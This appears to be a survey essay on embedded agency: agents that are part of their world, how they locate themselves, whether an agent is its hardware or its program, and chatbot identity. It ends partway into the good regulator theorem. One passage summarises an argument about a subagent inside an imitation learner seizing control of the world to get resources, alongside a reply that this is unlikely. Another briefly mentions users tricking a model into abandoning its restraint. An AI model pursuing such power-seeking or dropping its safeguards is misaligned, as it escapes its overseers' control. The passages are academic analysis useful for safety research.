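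Bensinger's example is an agent called Cai, which lives in a grid of coloured tiles and wants as many of them as possible to be grey. Suppose Cai can turn one tile grey in each of the next 100 steps, and that dropping an anvil on the black tiles that make up its body would immediately turn five more tiles grey. If Cai's world model includes those black tiles but not the fact that they compute its choices, Cai expects 105 grey tiles from dropping the anvil and 100 from leaving it alone. It therefore drops the anvil and gets only five, because the anvil destroys the body it needed to make the other 100.

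A naturalized Cai does better, without needing to fear death or value survival for its own sake. It has learned that its perceptions depend on a sensor on its left side and its actions on a motor on its right. It protects the sensor because, if the sensor broke, its actions would no longer fit its surroundings and there would be fewer grey tiles. For the same reason, it avoids a pill that would change the part of its brain that stores its goals.

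V_V, a commenter on Bensinger's post, objected that an ordinary dualistic agent can avoid anvils too. The agent only has to represent "the anvil destroys me" as a state of the world in which it can never again get any reward. Bensinger agreed. Hutter's imagined robot is a similar example, since it could learn that a flat battery is followed by low rewards.

A robot can let its battery run down, recover and remember the result, but it still can't learn about anvils by trial and error. V_V pointed out that this is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, whenever a mistake is irreversible, and doubted that it has a general solution without prior knowledge or supervision. A self-model is one way to get such knowledge. If the warehouse robot sees an anvil flatten the other robot and knows that the two are built alike, it can work out what an anvil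 would do to its own body. Without a self-model, its programmers would have to anticipate each danger and teach the robot to avoid the sights and sounds that go with it.

V_V also doubted that the distinction between dualistic and naturalized agents is fundamental, because people start out as intuitive dualists and still learn that drugs and head injuries change how they think. This is a good reason not to require an agent to start with a correct self-model. But a learner can make this discovery only if its hypotheses allow for it, and AIXI's don't.

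### A universe that computes the agent

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) describes naturalized induction as a task in which an agent must use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent. He asks how to define this task precisely, using as his model Ray Solomonoff's 1964 definition of the corresponding task for a predictor outside its environment.

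In Solomonoff's version, the possible environments are all computer programs that output bits, the predictor's score depends on the probability it gives to each bit before seeing it, and shorter programs get more weight, as in AIXI. Soares finds that none of these three parts carries over.

Most programs don't contain the agent, so it would be strange to test the agent on them. We could keep only the ones that embed its algorithm, but there is no agreed definition of "embed". The list should also include the real world, but physicists have been wrong about how the world works before, when they long believed it was Newtonian.

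Scoring is harder because the agent can interfere with what it predicts. A robot that tapes over its own camera will predict every image correctly from then on. It isn't obvious whether the robot should lose points for this, or gain points for building a better camera. Nobody has a standard measure of simplicity for "possible realities" in general, either.

Soares shows that limiting Solomonoff's method to worlds of a manageable size makes a predictor assign zero probability to its own existence. Suppose the predictor considers only programs below a certain length that take at most *t* steps between one observation and the next. Running them all takes the predictor itself more than *t* steps per observation. With 1,000 programs and a limit of a million steps, for instance, it might need a billion. Any world that computes this predictor must take at least as long as the predictor does, so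 the predictor considers no such world.

Soares also describes a game that shows why an agent needs to know where it is in the world as well as what its actions do. The agent can accept one prize from a box, or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires reversing a hash, a calculation that is easy in one direction and extremely laborious in the other. The box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat.

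| What the agent does | Stays cool | Overheats |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one prize | 1 | 0 |
| Cracks the box | 10 | 0 |

A dualistic agent treats the reward as a function of its outputs. In this game, the same output can earn ten prizes or none, depending on how much work went into producing it. Two agents that always give the same answers could get different scores because one has a more efficient chip. Soares says no environment in Hutter's framework captures this game.

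We could try to repair the framework by counting "thinks for an hour, then cracks the box" as a different action from "guesses at once and cracks the box". But the agent can't know how much heat an hour's thought gives off unless it knows which physical object is doing its thinking.

### Looking for one machine inside another

If the agent knows its own program, it can look for that program in its world model. One way to make this precise is to write both as Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. We can draw the table as a diagram with a dot for each internal state and an arrow for each possible step. The label on each arrow gives the symbol the machine reads, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves.

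Let *A* be the agent's machine and *M* the machine that computes the world model. The search looks for a pairing between the states (dots) in *A*'s diagram and states in *M*'s. Every starting state of *A* must have a partner, and whenever *A* has an arrow from *p* to *p*′, the partner of *p* must have an arrow with the same label that leads to a partner of *p*′. This is a one-way version of the matching between the two turnstiles, since *M* must be able to do whatever *A* does but can also do other things. A computer can check quickly whether such a pairing exists. If it does, the paired states in *M* show where in the model the agent runs.

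Such a match is too strict for an embedded agent. Once *M* begins to copy *A*, it carries out all of *A*'s steps without a break, as if the rest of the world stood still while the agent was thinking and no anvil could land on the agent partway through.

A looser match lets *M* take other steps between the ones that copy *A*'s. After copying one step, *M* only needs at least one route to a state where it can copy the next. The rest of the world can then keep changing while the agent thinks. Other routes from the same state may also exist, such as one in which an anvil lands and the agent's computation never finishes.

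This definition of "embed" is precise, but it depends on how the agent's program is written. Suppose the agent only copies a symbol into the next square of the tape and returns. A machine in the model might do the same thing with extra steps, and the search would miss it. Accepting any program with the same results as *A* would solve this, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always give the same results.

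A more basic problem in the warehouse is that the search finds both robots, because both run the program, and cannot tell which one is receiving the agent's images. The agent either still needs a bridge hypothesis or has to accept that it is the program, wherever that program runs.

### Which computations are running?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2021 as a theory of naturalized induction. In this theory, an agent has joint beliefs about the physical state of the world and the outputs of various programs, including its own. It uses these beliefs to infer which programs the world is running.

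An agent finds itself in its world model by looking for the places where the world runs the agent's program. Roughly, the world runs a program if physical facts depend on the program's output. A pocket calculator working out 7 × 8 shows 56, but if the answer were 54, it would show 54. The number 56 painted on a door would stay the same. The calculator is therefore running a multiplication and the door isn't, although both display the right answer.

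The theory then has no separate rule that turns matter into experience. Seeing a bright lamp consists of the world running the agent's program with a bright image as the input. If two robots run the same program on the same inputs, that is one computation under the theory, so the agent doesn't have to ask which robot it is.

"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the agent deals with ignorance. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, uses the example of an agent that sees one bit a day and has a hypothesis about the even-numbered bits but no idea about the odd ones. A Bayesian still has to choose probabilities for the odd bits, whereas an infra-Bayesian keeps a set of probability distributions, one for every way the odd bits might behave, and plans for the worst of them. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked what would be lost by averaging over the set.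 One reason Kosoy gave against averaging was that it is unclear how to do it when the space has infinitely many dimensions.

This suits an agent that is smaller than its world, because the agent can hold a hypothesis that is true of the warehouse without having to guess about the rest of the universe, which it lacks the memory to represent.

In Kosoy's original version of the theory, an agent can never prefer that fewer computations run, so it could not regard a computation that amounts to someone's suffering as worse than no computation at all. The theory also describes ideal agents, and using beliefs about physics to work out which programs are running would be far beyond any real computer. Wyeth and Hutter set it aside as one of the more extreme departures from universal artificial intelligence, the theory built around AIXI.

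### Universal agents that predict themselves

Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues, both from 2025, stay closer to AIXI but also predict their own actions.

In joint AIXI, each action counts as evidence about the world, because hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight. As a result, joint AIXI can fail in the environment that echoes every action. For a badly chosen sequence of actions, the probability it assigns to a complete record of correct echoes shrinks towards zero. For ordinary AIXI, that probability stays above a fixed positive number, because one of its hypotheses is that the environment echoes its actions, and the predictions of that hypothesis are always correct.

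Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so realizability (the assumption that the true process is among those hypotheses) fails from the start. With little else to assume, Wyeth and Hutter treated the actions as if an adversary had picked them.

Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to one fixes it in deterministic environments. They may add up to less than one because its hypotheses can stop producing output. If it gives 0.6 to a 1 and 0.1 to a 0, the missing 0.3 is the probability that the history ends. Dividing both numbers by 0.7 gives about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this also works in environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled the question.

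Wyeth and Hutter prefer an older design that gives AIXI a reflective oracle, a device that can answer questions about machines that use it. The agent's list of possible worlds then includes the agent itself, so it can consider the process that produces its actions. A program can also approximate this agent's behaviour more and more closely, although it can't determine how close it has come. The agent still needs unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to its own reasoning.

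Meulemans and colleagues' main assumption is a form of realizability that game theorists call a grain of truth: the agent must assign some positive probability to the true universe, which includes the agent itself. A 1962 theorem by the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then guarantees, with probability one, that the agent's predictions about the entire future approach the true probabilities. This holds even in an unstable universe, such as one containing other agents that are still learning.

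The assumption is hard to satisfy when there are two agents. Suppose agent 1 has a list of policies that agent 2 might follow, and agent 2 has a list for agent 1. Each agent works out its best response, but agent 2's response is not on agent 1's list. Adding it changes agent 1's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may no longer be on agent 2's list. Adding that response to agent 2's list changes agent 2's best response again. The agents need lists that already include the policies of the agents using them.

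Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable prediction method exists, which they call the Reflective Universal Inductor. Its hypotheses can include universes containing agents that use the same method, and it offers an alternative to reflective oracles. They also prove that each such agent's behaviour eventually comes close to the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself and about how similar the other agents are to it.

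The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe expect similarity before they have seen any. Suppose a program for a warehouse robot is 1,000 bits long. A world with two different robots needs 2,000 bits for their programs. A world with two identical robots can store the program once and add an instruction to copy it, which takes perhaps 20 bits. Its description is therefore 980 bits shorter, and its starting weight is 2⁹⁸⁰ times greater. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that, with a preference for simple universes, an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment.

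Since these universes generate the agent's actions, they can represent a blow to the head that changes how the agent chooses, which AIXI's hypotheses can't. But the agent still doesn't find its head in the universe, because each universe generates a sequence of symbols already divided into this agent's actions and observations. The designer supplies that labelling, which serves as the bridge. The warehouse robot could predict every image it will receive and every move it will make without working out which robot is making those moves.

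### Should a world model have inputs?

Michael Cohen, of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks it is a mistake to search for a world model without inputs and outputs. His argument comes from a paper on a different subject, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), in which he and Hutter reply to several arguments that an advanced AI system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction.

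One of those arguments starts from the idea that predicting people well requires deciding what to pay attention to. The system might then contain a "subagent" that makes these decisions in order to predict accurately. If the subagent noticed that its decisions are also physical events in a computer on Earth, it might try to take over the world to get more resources for predicting.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the subagent probably wouldn't notice. They compare two models the subagent could have of its own actions. In the simple model, an action sets a variable in the current computation, and its effects end when the computation does. In the other, an action changes the state of a particular computer on Earth, which can have further effects. Both models fit the subagent's experience so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect on anything else until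 it produces a result. By Ockham's razor, the subagent should favor the simple model.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the physical model requires more than knowledge of Earth, even though Earth contains the computer and the subagent must already know a lot about Earth to predict people. A perfect model of Earth would contain the action that the computer actually takes. To choose, the subagent has to compare that action with ones the computer doesn't take. For each of these, it must change the computer's state in the model, and the laws of physics don't include a rule for making that change.

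They conclude that something has to connect an agent to its world model, and they insist that this is "not a mistaken, dualistic, philosophical hang-up". The world has no inputs or outputs, but an agent that compares actions needs a function that takes an action as input and predicts what it would lead to. The alternative is a model that outputs actions and observations together, so that the agent can look up what usually accompanies each action, but this model also has to be connected to the agent.

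The connection also has a drawback. A complete explanation of some data has to cover both how the world works and where in the world the data comes from. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the second part is long enough for bizarre explanations to compete, such as one in which intelligent beings in some other world broadcast this data to influence whoever is predicting it. Cohen and Hutter answer that those beings would have to pick out the same spot on Earth, so that explanation would be no shorter.

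Writers on embedded agency can accept much of this. Bensinger doesn't reject the distinction between an agent's data and its hypotheses, and a bridge hypothesis connects the two with a rule that physics doesn't supply. He objects to Alice's rule because it is fixed. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't require a fixed rule, and the robot with the swapped wires needs one it can revise.

They can also point out that both ways of making the connection have known problems. An agent that asks what usually accompanies an action gets 0/0 if it is certain that it won't take that action. An agent that changes the model by hand needs to know what to change. In the game with the thermometer, changing only the output from "take one prize" to "crack the box" leaves out the heat, which decides the result. MIRI argues more broadly that embedded agents need more than approximate versions of what AIXI does,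 because they have to solve several problems that AIXI never faces.

Soares agrees with Cohen and Hutter that the simple model leaves out the physical side effects of an agent's own computation. Soares argues that an agent that can't represent its own heat will lose the prizes. Cohen and Hutter think the same omission makes the subagent likely to be harmless. Their argument depends on the claim that the subagent has never seen its own computation affect anything outside it. They admit that a computation can affect its surroundings, through heat for instance, but think it very unlikely that this has happened visibly by accident.

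A laptop that forecasts its own battery life can measure with its battery gauge how much charge each forecast uses. A program in a data centre that receives only text may have no way to observe the physical effects of its own computation.

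## Is the agent its hardware or the program running on it?

Suppose an engineer copies the program in that data centre to a new computer and then erases it from the old one. If the agent is the program, it has moved, but if it is the hardware, it is still in the old rack with nothing to run. The two answers also have different implications for other everyday events.

| What happens | If the agent is the hardware | If the agent is the program |
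|---|---|---|
| An engineer copies the program to a second computer | There is a second agent | One agent runs in two places |
| An engineer pauses the program for a year | The agent sits idle | The agent exists only in storage |
| An engineer moves the program to a new computer | A new agent takes over | The same agent continues |
| An engineer installs a different program | The same agent behaves differently | A new agent takes over |

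Both answers have odd consequences. If the agent is the hardware, a laptop that forecast its battery life yesterday and only plays chess today is the same agent on both days. If the agent is the program, it still exists when its only copy is a printout.

"Program" can also mean either the code alone or the code and its stored data. Suppose the two warehouse robots left the factory with the same code, but each has since recorded where it put hundreds of boxes. A copy of one robot's code and data could carry on from where that robot stopped, but a copy of the code alone couldn't find any of the boxes.

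### Computational dualism

Descartes held that mind and body are different substances that affect each other through the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. Bennett thinks AI researchers repeat this mistake when they imagine an intelligent program controlling a machine, and he calls it "computational dualism". Software corresponds to the mind and hardware to the body. The pineal gland corresponds to an interpreter, which is whatever turns a program's symbols into behaviour, such as a chip or another program.

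Let $f_1$ be the program, $f_2$ the interpreter and $f_3$ the world in which the agent pursues its goals. Bennett argues that performance is a property of all three together,

$$f_3(f_2(f_1))$$

and never of $f_1$ alone. Suppose the program is the string 001, and a robot's charger is two squares in front of it. One chip treats 0 as "move forward" and 1 as "turn left", so the robot reaches the charger. Another chip treats 0 as "turn left" and 1 as "move forward", so the robot turns around and drives one square away. Nothing in the string itself makes it a good program.

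Bennett and colleagues extend the point to machine code, the most basic form of software. They conclude that software is "nothing more than the state of hardware", because a machine-code instruction triggers whatever the engineers designed the chip to do.

Bennett wants to drop the distinction between hardware and program, not to say that the agent is the hardware. He rearranges the formula as $f_2(f_3(f_1))$, where the interpreter is now the laws of nature, the environment runs on those laws, and the mind is part of the environment. This follows enactivism, the view that mind, body and environment are inseparable. On that view, someone who works out a sum on paper is partly thinking with the paper. Still, his criticism directly challenges the view that the agent is the program, and his main evidence is a result about AIXI.

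### AIXI and the choice of universal machine

AIXI favours short programs, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and the universal computer *U* determines that language. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) asked how much the choice of *U* matters.

The distinction between hardware and program matters little for a predictor that only observes. If a 100-bit translator lets a second machine run the first machine's programs, then anything the first machine can describe takes at most 100 more bits to describe on the second. Switching machines therefore raises the limit on the predictor's total number of errors by at most a constant.

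An agent that acts has no such protection. Leike and Hutter take any policy π that a computer can carry out and construct a machine that makes AIXI follow it. Let ξ be AIXI's usual weighted average of environments. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The new machine's average is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

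where ε is a small positive number. While the agent follows π, the two environments predict the same things, so no observation can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.1, ν always has ten times the weight of ξ, or 10/11 of the total.

Suppose π is a mediocre policy with value 0.2, where the maximum is 1. Departing from π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so AIXI expects at most 1/11, about 0.09, from departing. Because this is less than 0.2, AIXI keeps following π and never discovers that the punishment isn't real. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The bad machine needs at most four extra bits to run the original machine's programs, so the same change would barely affect a predictor.

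In one example, a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If π gets only every third bit right, the AIXI that follows π averages one third per bit, while guessing by coin toss would average one half. An AIXI that cares only about the next reward has no such reason to follow π, because threats about later rewards don't affect its choices.

The result also undermines a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighting them as AIXI does. AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI. If the measure uses another machine, AIXI's score can be close to zero, and there is a machine on which an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. AIXI does meet a weaker standard, Pareto optimality, on every machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy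 does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for each policy there are environments in which it earns more reward than its rivals.

Bennett takes this as evidence that performance depends on $f_2(f_1)$. However, *U* is part of AIXI's definition, not the computer that AIXI runs on, and it determines which hypotheses count as simple. Two laptops with different chips could run the same approximation of AIXI, with the same *U*, and make the same choices. Changing *U* could change those choices on either laptop. Changing *U* is therefore closer to rewriting the program than to replacing the hardware. Bennett presents his formula as an informal analogy, made "with significant abuse of notation", and the analogy does not fit *U*.

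Leike and Hutter also trace the problem to AIXI not exploring enough to correct its starting assumptions, which they say is true of Bayesian learning agents in general. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that explores more. Its average performance approaches the best possible whichever machine defines its weights, so at least one kind of optimality doesn't depend on the machine. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, since an agent can meet it by walking into a trap where no policy does well.

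The theorem therefore supports the claim that no program is the most intelligent until someone chooses how to weight the possible environments, which is narrower than Bennett's claim. Soares's game with the heat-sensitive box is better evidence that hardware matters, because a more efficient chip can change the score in that game.

### Mortal and immortal computation

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton drew a related distinction in 2022. Engineers work hard to make every ordinary computer chip of a given design behave identically, so a program can outlast any particular machine. Hinton calls this immortal computation. A system could instead learn to use the peculiarities of its own hardware, and such hardware could be much cheaper to make and run. Hinton calls this mortal computation because what the system learns is useful only on that hardware and is lost when the hardware fails.

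An analog chip uses currents to represent numbers. A flaw nobody has measured might make a connection on chip A multiply its input by 1.1 times its setting, while the matching connection on chip B multiplies by 0.9 times its setting. If chip A needs to multiply by 0.99, it will learn the setting 0.9. On chip B, the same setting multiplies by only 0.81. With millions of such connections, the copied settings may be useless. Chip B could still learn from chip A by training to imitate its outputs, but this would pass on only some of what chip A had learned.

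For mortal computation, the view that the agent is its hardware is much more attractive. An engineer can't move the agent to another chip by copying its settings, because what those settings make the agent do depends on the original chip's flaws.

Bennett says that immortal computations "do not exist and never have", unless there is a separate realm of pure mathematics. This is true if "immortal" means needing no hardware. But in Hinton's sense, a computation is immortal if it can outlast each machine that runs it, and ordinary software does this whenever somebody restores a backup to a new laptop.

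### The same program on different hardware

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a pain because of its role: what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what it leads the agent to do. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for this view in the 1960s. An octopus and a person have very different nervous systems, but both might have a state that plays the role of pain. Philosophers call this multiple realisation.

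Applied to computers, the argument is that relays and transistors can go through the same pattern of states. If the pattern makes something the agent it is, the agent can't be a particular piece of hardware, because different hardware could have had the same pattern. The disputed premise is that the pattern makes something the agent it is. Someone who thinks an agent's heat or energy use is part of what it is can accept that relays and transistors can share a pattern and still reject the conclusion.

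Bennett claims that two computers identical in every bit must have the same software, which means that the hardware's state determines the software. This doesn't refute the argument from multiple realisation, which requires only that computers with the same software can differ in their hardware.

The interpreter is a more serious problem, but functionalists can answer it too. The second chip can reach the charger with the string 110 instead of 001. The string and the chip are different, but $f_2(f_1)$ is still forward, forward, turn left. A functionalist can say that the agent is this pattern of behaviour and internal change, whichever string and chip produce it. This means giving up the idea that a stored file is an agent by itself, which seems an improvement because the printout in the drawer then doesn't count as an agent either.

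Bennett could answer that someone still has to decide which physical events count as "forward". This is easy to check for wheels but harder for a chip's internal states, and under a loose enough interpretation, the molecules of a rock could count as running almost any program. Functionalists usually respond that a system must also be set up so that it would respond correctly to inputs it never receives. The rock fails this test, but people disagree about how strict the test should be.

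The formula also contains the world, $f_3$. If an engineer moves the charger, the robot's performance changes, but that is no reason to call the charger part of the robot. If depending on something else prevented the program from being the agent, it would also rule out the hardware, which depends on the world. As an enactivist, Bennett might welcome that result, but it doesn't favour hardware over programs. His own alternative describes minds by their inputs and outputs, and he calls it "akin to functionalist explanations".

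Bennett's argument shows that a program always needs some physical implementation and that claims about its performance should specify which one, but not that an agent needs the hardware it started on.

### Twin robots

The two warehouse robots run the same code. They are two agents if an agent is its hardware, but one agent with two bodies if an agent is the program. Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, the two even count as one computation while their inputs match.

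Bennett and colleagues count two, because they describe each body by physical facts about it. They admit that treating a body as an abstract type, such as a model of robot, would be more intuitive, but they reject this approach because what an abstraction means depends on how something interprets it. That would bring back the problem of the interpreter.

Some of this disagreement is about words. Two copies of a novel are two books but one work, and two robots can be two agents that run one program. But the answers have different consequences if an anvil destroys robot 1. If the agent is the hardware, it is gone. If the agent is the shared code, it has lost only one of its bodies. If the agent is the code together with its data, its survival depends on whether anybody backed up robot 1's record of where it put the boxes.

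### An environment that computes the agent

Orseau and Ring put the program inside the world in two stages. In the first, which they call space embedding, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment. At each step the agent's policy proposes its own next version, but the environment determines what that version is. An engineer might install a better one, or an accident might damage it. The agent can in principle predict such changes, but it still runs on an unlimited computer outside the world.

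An environment that contains the agent's code can also treat agents differently based on that code. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that never rewards it and always rewards every other agent. So no agent can do at least as well as all the others in every environment.

In the second step, space-time embedding, the environment runs the program too. The agent gets as much computing time as its surroundings allow, and it may be able to improve the machine it runs on. Let $\pi_t$ be the bits that make up the agent at step *t*. The value of a history is

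$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here ρ is the probability that the environment turns the earlier bits into $\pi_t$, *u* is a score between 0 and 1 for the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step *t*. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among programs up to a fixed length in bits. The equation doesn't separate actions from observations and, unlike AIXI's rule, it maximises only over the choice of initial program.

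One example is an agent in the Game of Life that begins as a square patch of cells. Its score is 1 as long as one part of it, its "heart", keeps a certain pattern, and 0 afterwards. Gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting pattern is the one whose heart survives longest on average. A large enough patch might have room for a pattern that detects gliders and avoids them.

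However, Orseau and Ring's definition still has one "arg max", which selects the initial program, $\pi_1$, before the world starts running. They say that only the processes that define this program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. But the programmers are part of the world too, as they acknowledge, so the initial program ultimately comes from the world's initial conditions.

This problem is minor if the definition is a standard for comparing designs, since an engineer can rank bridges without being part of any of them. It is more serious for a theory of rational choice, because a designer can use the definition to decide which agent to build, but it doesn't explain how the agent should choose once it is running.

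The definition doesn't settle whether the agent is its hardware or its program either. In the Game of Life, the program is an arrangement of cells, so program and hardware coincide at the start. Orseau and Ring note that the boundary between the agent and its environment may then blur or disappear. They ask "Who is the agent?" and suggest it might be the initial program or the scoring function, among other possibilities, but they don't choose one.

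### Copying an agent and deleting the original

In two papers from 2014, Orseau modelled agents that can move or copy themselves between "slots", places where an agent can run. He asked whether an agent would agree to be copied into a second slot, and whether it would still agree if one of the copies had to be deleted afterwards. The answer depends on what the agent counts as its own future.

Suppose a robot's program earns 1 for each hour of work. Its old computer will last 10 more hours, and a new one would last 16. An engineer offers to copy the program and its data to the new computer, run both for an hour in separate robots, and then wipe the old computer.

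| What the agent counts as its future | Value of refusing | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Work done on the old computer | 10 | 1 |
| Work done by the copy that survives | 10 | 16 |
| Work done by all copies together | 10 | 17 |
| Average work per copy | 10 | 8.5 |

If the agent is its hardware, only the first row applies and it should refuse. The other three rows are all ways of caring about the program, but they don't all lead to the same choice, so deciding that the agent is the program isn't enough to decide whether it should accept. An agent that expects to find itself on either computer with equal probability, like the warehouse robot that didn't know which camera it had, would use the average and also refuse.

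If the engineer wipes the old computer at the moment of copying, only one copy ever runs, and all three program-based values are 16. If the old computer runs for one more second, the average drops to about 8. It seems strange that one extra second of work could make the offer so much worse, which is a reason to distrust the average. But the overlap does make some difference, because after an hour the old computer has recorded things that the new one hasn't, and wiping it destroys those records unless someone transfers them.

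Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) considers a similar case about people, in which a teletransporter destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact replica on Mars. According to *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, an essay on the identity of chatbots, using the teletransporter is as bad as death if personal identity requires enough of the same physical processes to continue. Parfit thinks what matters is overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits, whatever causes them, and the replica has those. Without the hour of overlap, the engineer's offer would do to the program what the teletransporter does to the traveller. With the overlap, both copies have the connections Parfit describes, but they can't both be identical to the original because they aren't identical to each other.

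### What is the agent in a language model service?

Companies that run chatbots routinely do something like this. A chatbot uses a large language model, a program that produces text. The model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights, and the company keeps copies of them on many machines. One machine can work on many conversations at once, and a single conversation might get its first reply from a machine in New York, its second from one in Texas and its third from one in California.

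In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users interact with "quasi-agents", a term that doesn't presuppose minds. He identifies these with virtual entities tied to conversation threads, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out his reasons and their own view.

The first candidate for the agent is the model, defined by its weights and design. But the weights stay the same throughout a conversation, while the thing the user is talking to seems to learn the user's name. The same weights also produce such different behaviour in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires explains it all.

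Identifying the agent with a particular machine works no better. A machine handles parts of many conversations and often doesn't handle any of them from start to finish, so on this view a user who exchanged ten messages might have talked to ten agents. This is a practical problem for the hardware answer, which worked well for a robot with one computer.

The next candidate is the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. The essay on chatbots illustrates this with another of Chalmers's examples, the shopping cart on a retailer's website. Several machines may store and update the cart, but the customer can still add items and find them there later.

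A thread is a series of virtual instances, each of which inherits the conversation so far from the previous one. Chalmers prefers the thread because a service may switch to a different model partway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin argue, based on how these models work, that a change of model should count as one mind replacing another.

For each token, a language model computes and stores lists of numbers that later steps can draw on. In Llama 3 70B, a medium-sized model, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. These links can carry something like a plan. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and found a representation of "rabbit" inside the model before it wrote any of the line. The line ended with "a starving rabbit".

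Suppose the service moves the conversation to another machine after the words "His hunger". The new machine usually rebuilds the stored numbers by processing the transcript again. If it runs the same model, it gets almost the same numbers, including those that encode the plan to end the line with "rabbit". A different model can't use the old numbers and computes its own from the same text, so it might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the virtual instance survives a change of machine but not a change of model. They grant that this is debatable, since brain surgery could conceivably replace a person's mental states just as abruptly.

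Bennett's formula fits this example better than it fits AIXI. The transcript is like the program $f_1$, and the weights are like the interpreter $f_2$. The same transcript leads to "rabbit" under one set of weights and "habit" under another. But this interpreter is itself software, and replacing the chips it runs on changes almost nothing.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. In 2025 he argued that users suffer from a "persisting interlocutor illusion", because each reply is a separate event, connected to the others mainly by the transcript. He compares this with a patient who sees a new doctor at every appointment. Detailed notes don't make the new doctor the same person as the old one.

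Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that two running copies of a model are more alike than two doctors. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions, the patient might reasonably say that the doctor had continued. They also think, contrary to Birch, that the character emerges from the exchange between the user and the model, as each anticipates the other, so it can continue even if the service switches models.

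This view relies on the idea that something has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is the best way to predict its behaviour. Keeling and Street leave open whether that idea is correct. Birch could accept that the attributions are useful and still deny that anything persists. Pointing to the links inside the model is a more direct reply to his claim that the transcript is the main connection, although a machine that takes over a conversation normally rebuilds those links from the transcript.

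The model's character can also change abruptly during a long conversation, for example when a user tricks it into dropping its usual restraint. Beckmann and Butlin therefore propose two further candidates based on personas, which are stable profiles of values and traits. One is the part of a virtual instance during which a single persona is active. The other is a persona across all of a model's conversations, so thousands of users could be talking to the same one.

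In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) argues that recognising a character doesn't identify an individual. A listener may recognise David Gilmour's style in an unfamiliar guitar solo, even if an imitator is playing it. Similarly, a user may recognise a reply as typical of Claude without knowing which model, machine or conversation produced it, and another model could have the same manner. Loi presents this as a hypothesis and has not run the blind tests it needs.

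Asking a model what it is won't settle whether the agent is the hardware or the program. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that "I" in a chatbot's reply might refer to the model, the service, the character, the session or a role in the conversation. Developers can also influence the answer. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to identify with their weights, a single instance, a whole family of models, a goal or a preference. Each self-conception comes with its own criteria for when the "I" continues and when it ends. Training a model to call itself its weights changes how it talks, and perhaps how it behaves, but isn't evidence that the weights are the agent.

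Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticizes Chalmers for concentrating on the mechanics of these systems and neglecting phenomenology, or what experience is like. But even the mechanics leave hard cases. Many chatbots let a user edit an earlier message and get a second continuation of the same conversation. Both continuations have the same weights and the same past up to the edit, and any of the company's machines might run either one. If the user then deletes one, this raises the same question for Chalmers's threads as the engineer's offer raised for the robot, except that no old computer marks one continuation as the original.

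## Does acting well require a model of the world?

An agent doesn't always seem to need a good world model to act well. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable with little more than a sensor and a switch, and a doorstop holds a door open with neither. Researchers have proved several theorems about whether successful agents must have world models. The theorems seem to conflict, mostly because their definitions of success and of a model differ.

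### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims to prove the statement in its title. It also concludes that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate its owner's survival successfully and efficiently.

In their set-up, an event happens in a system, a regulator responds, and the event and the response together determine an outcome. Suppose half of all nights are cold and half are mild, and a heater has two settings. The table gives the room's temperature the next morning.

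| Night | High heat | Low heat |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 degrees | 15 degrees |
| Mild | 25 degrees | 20 degrees |

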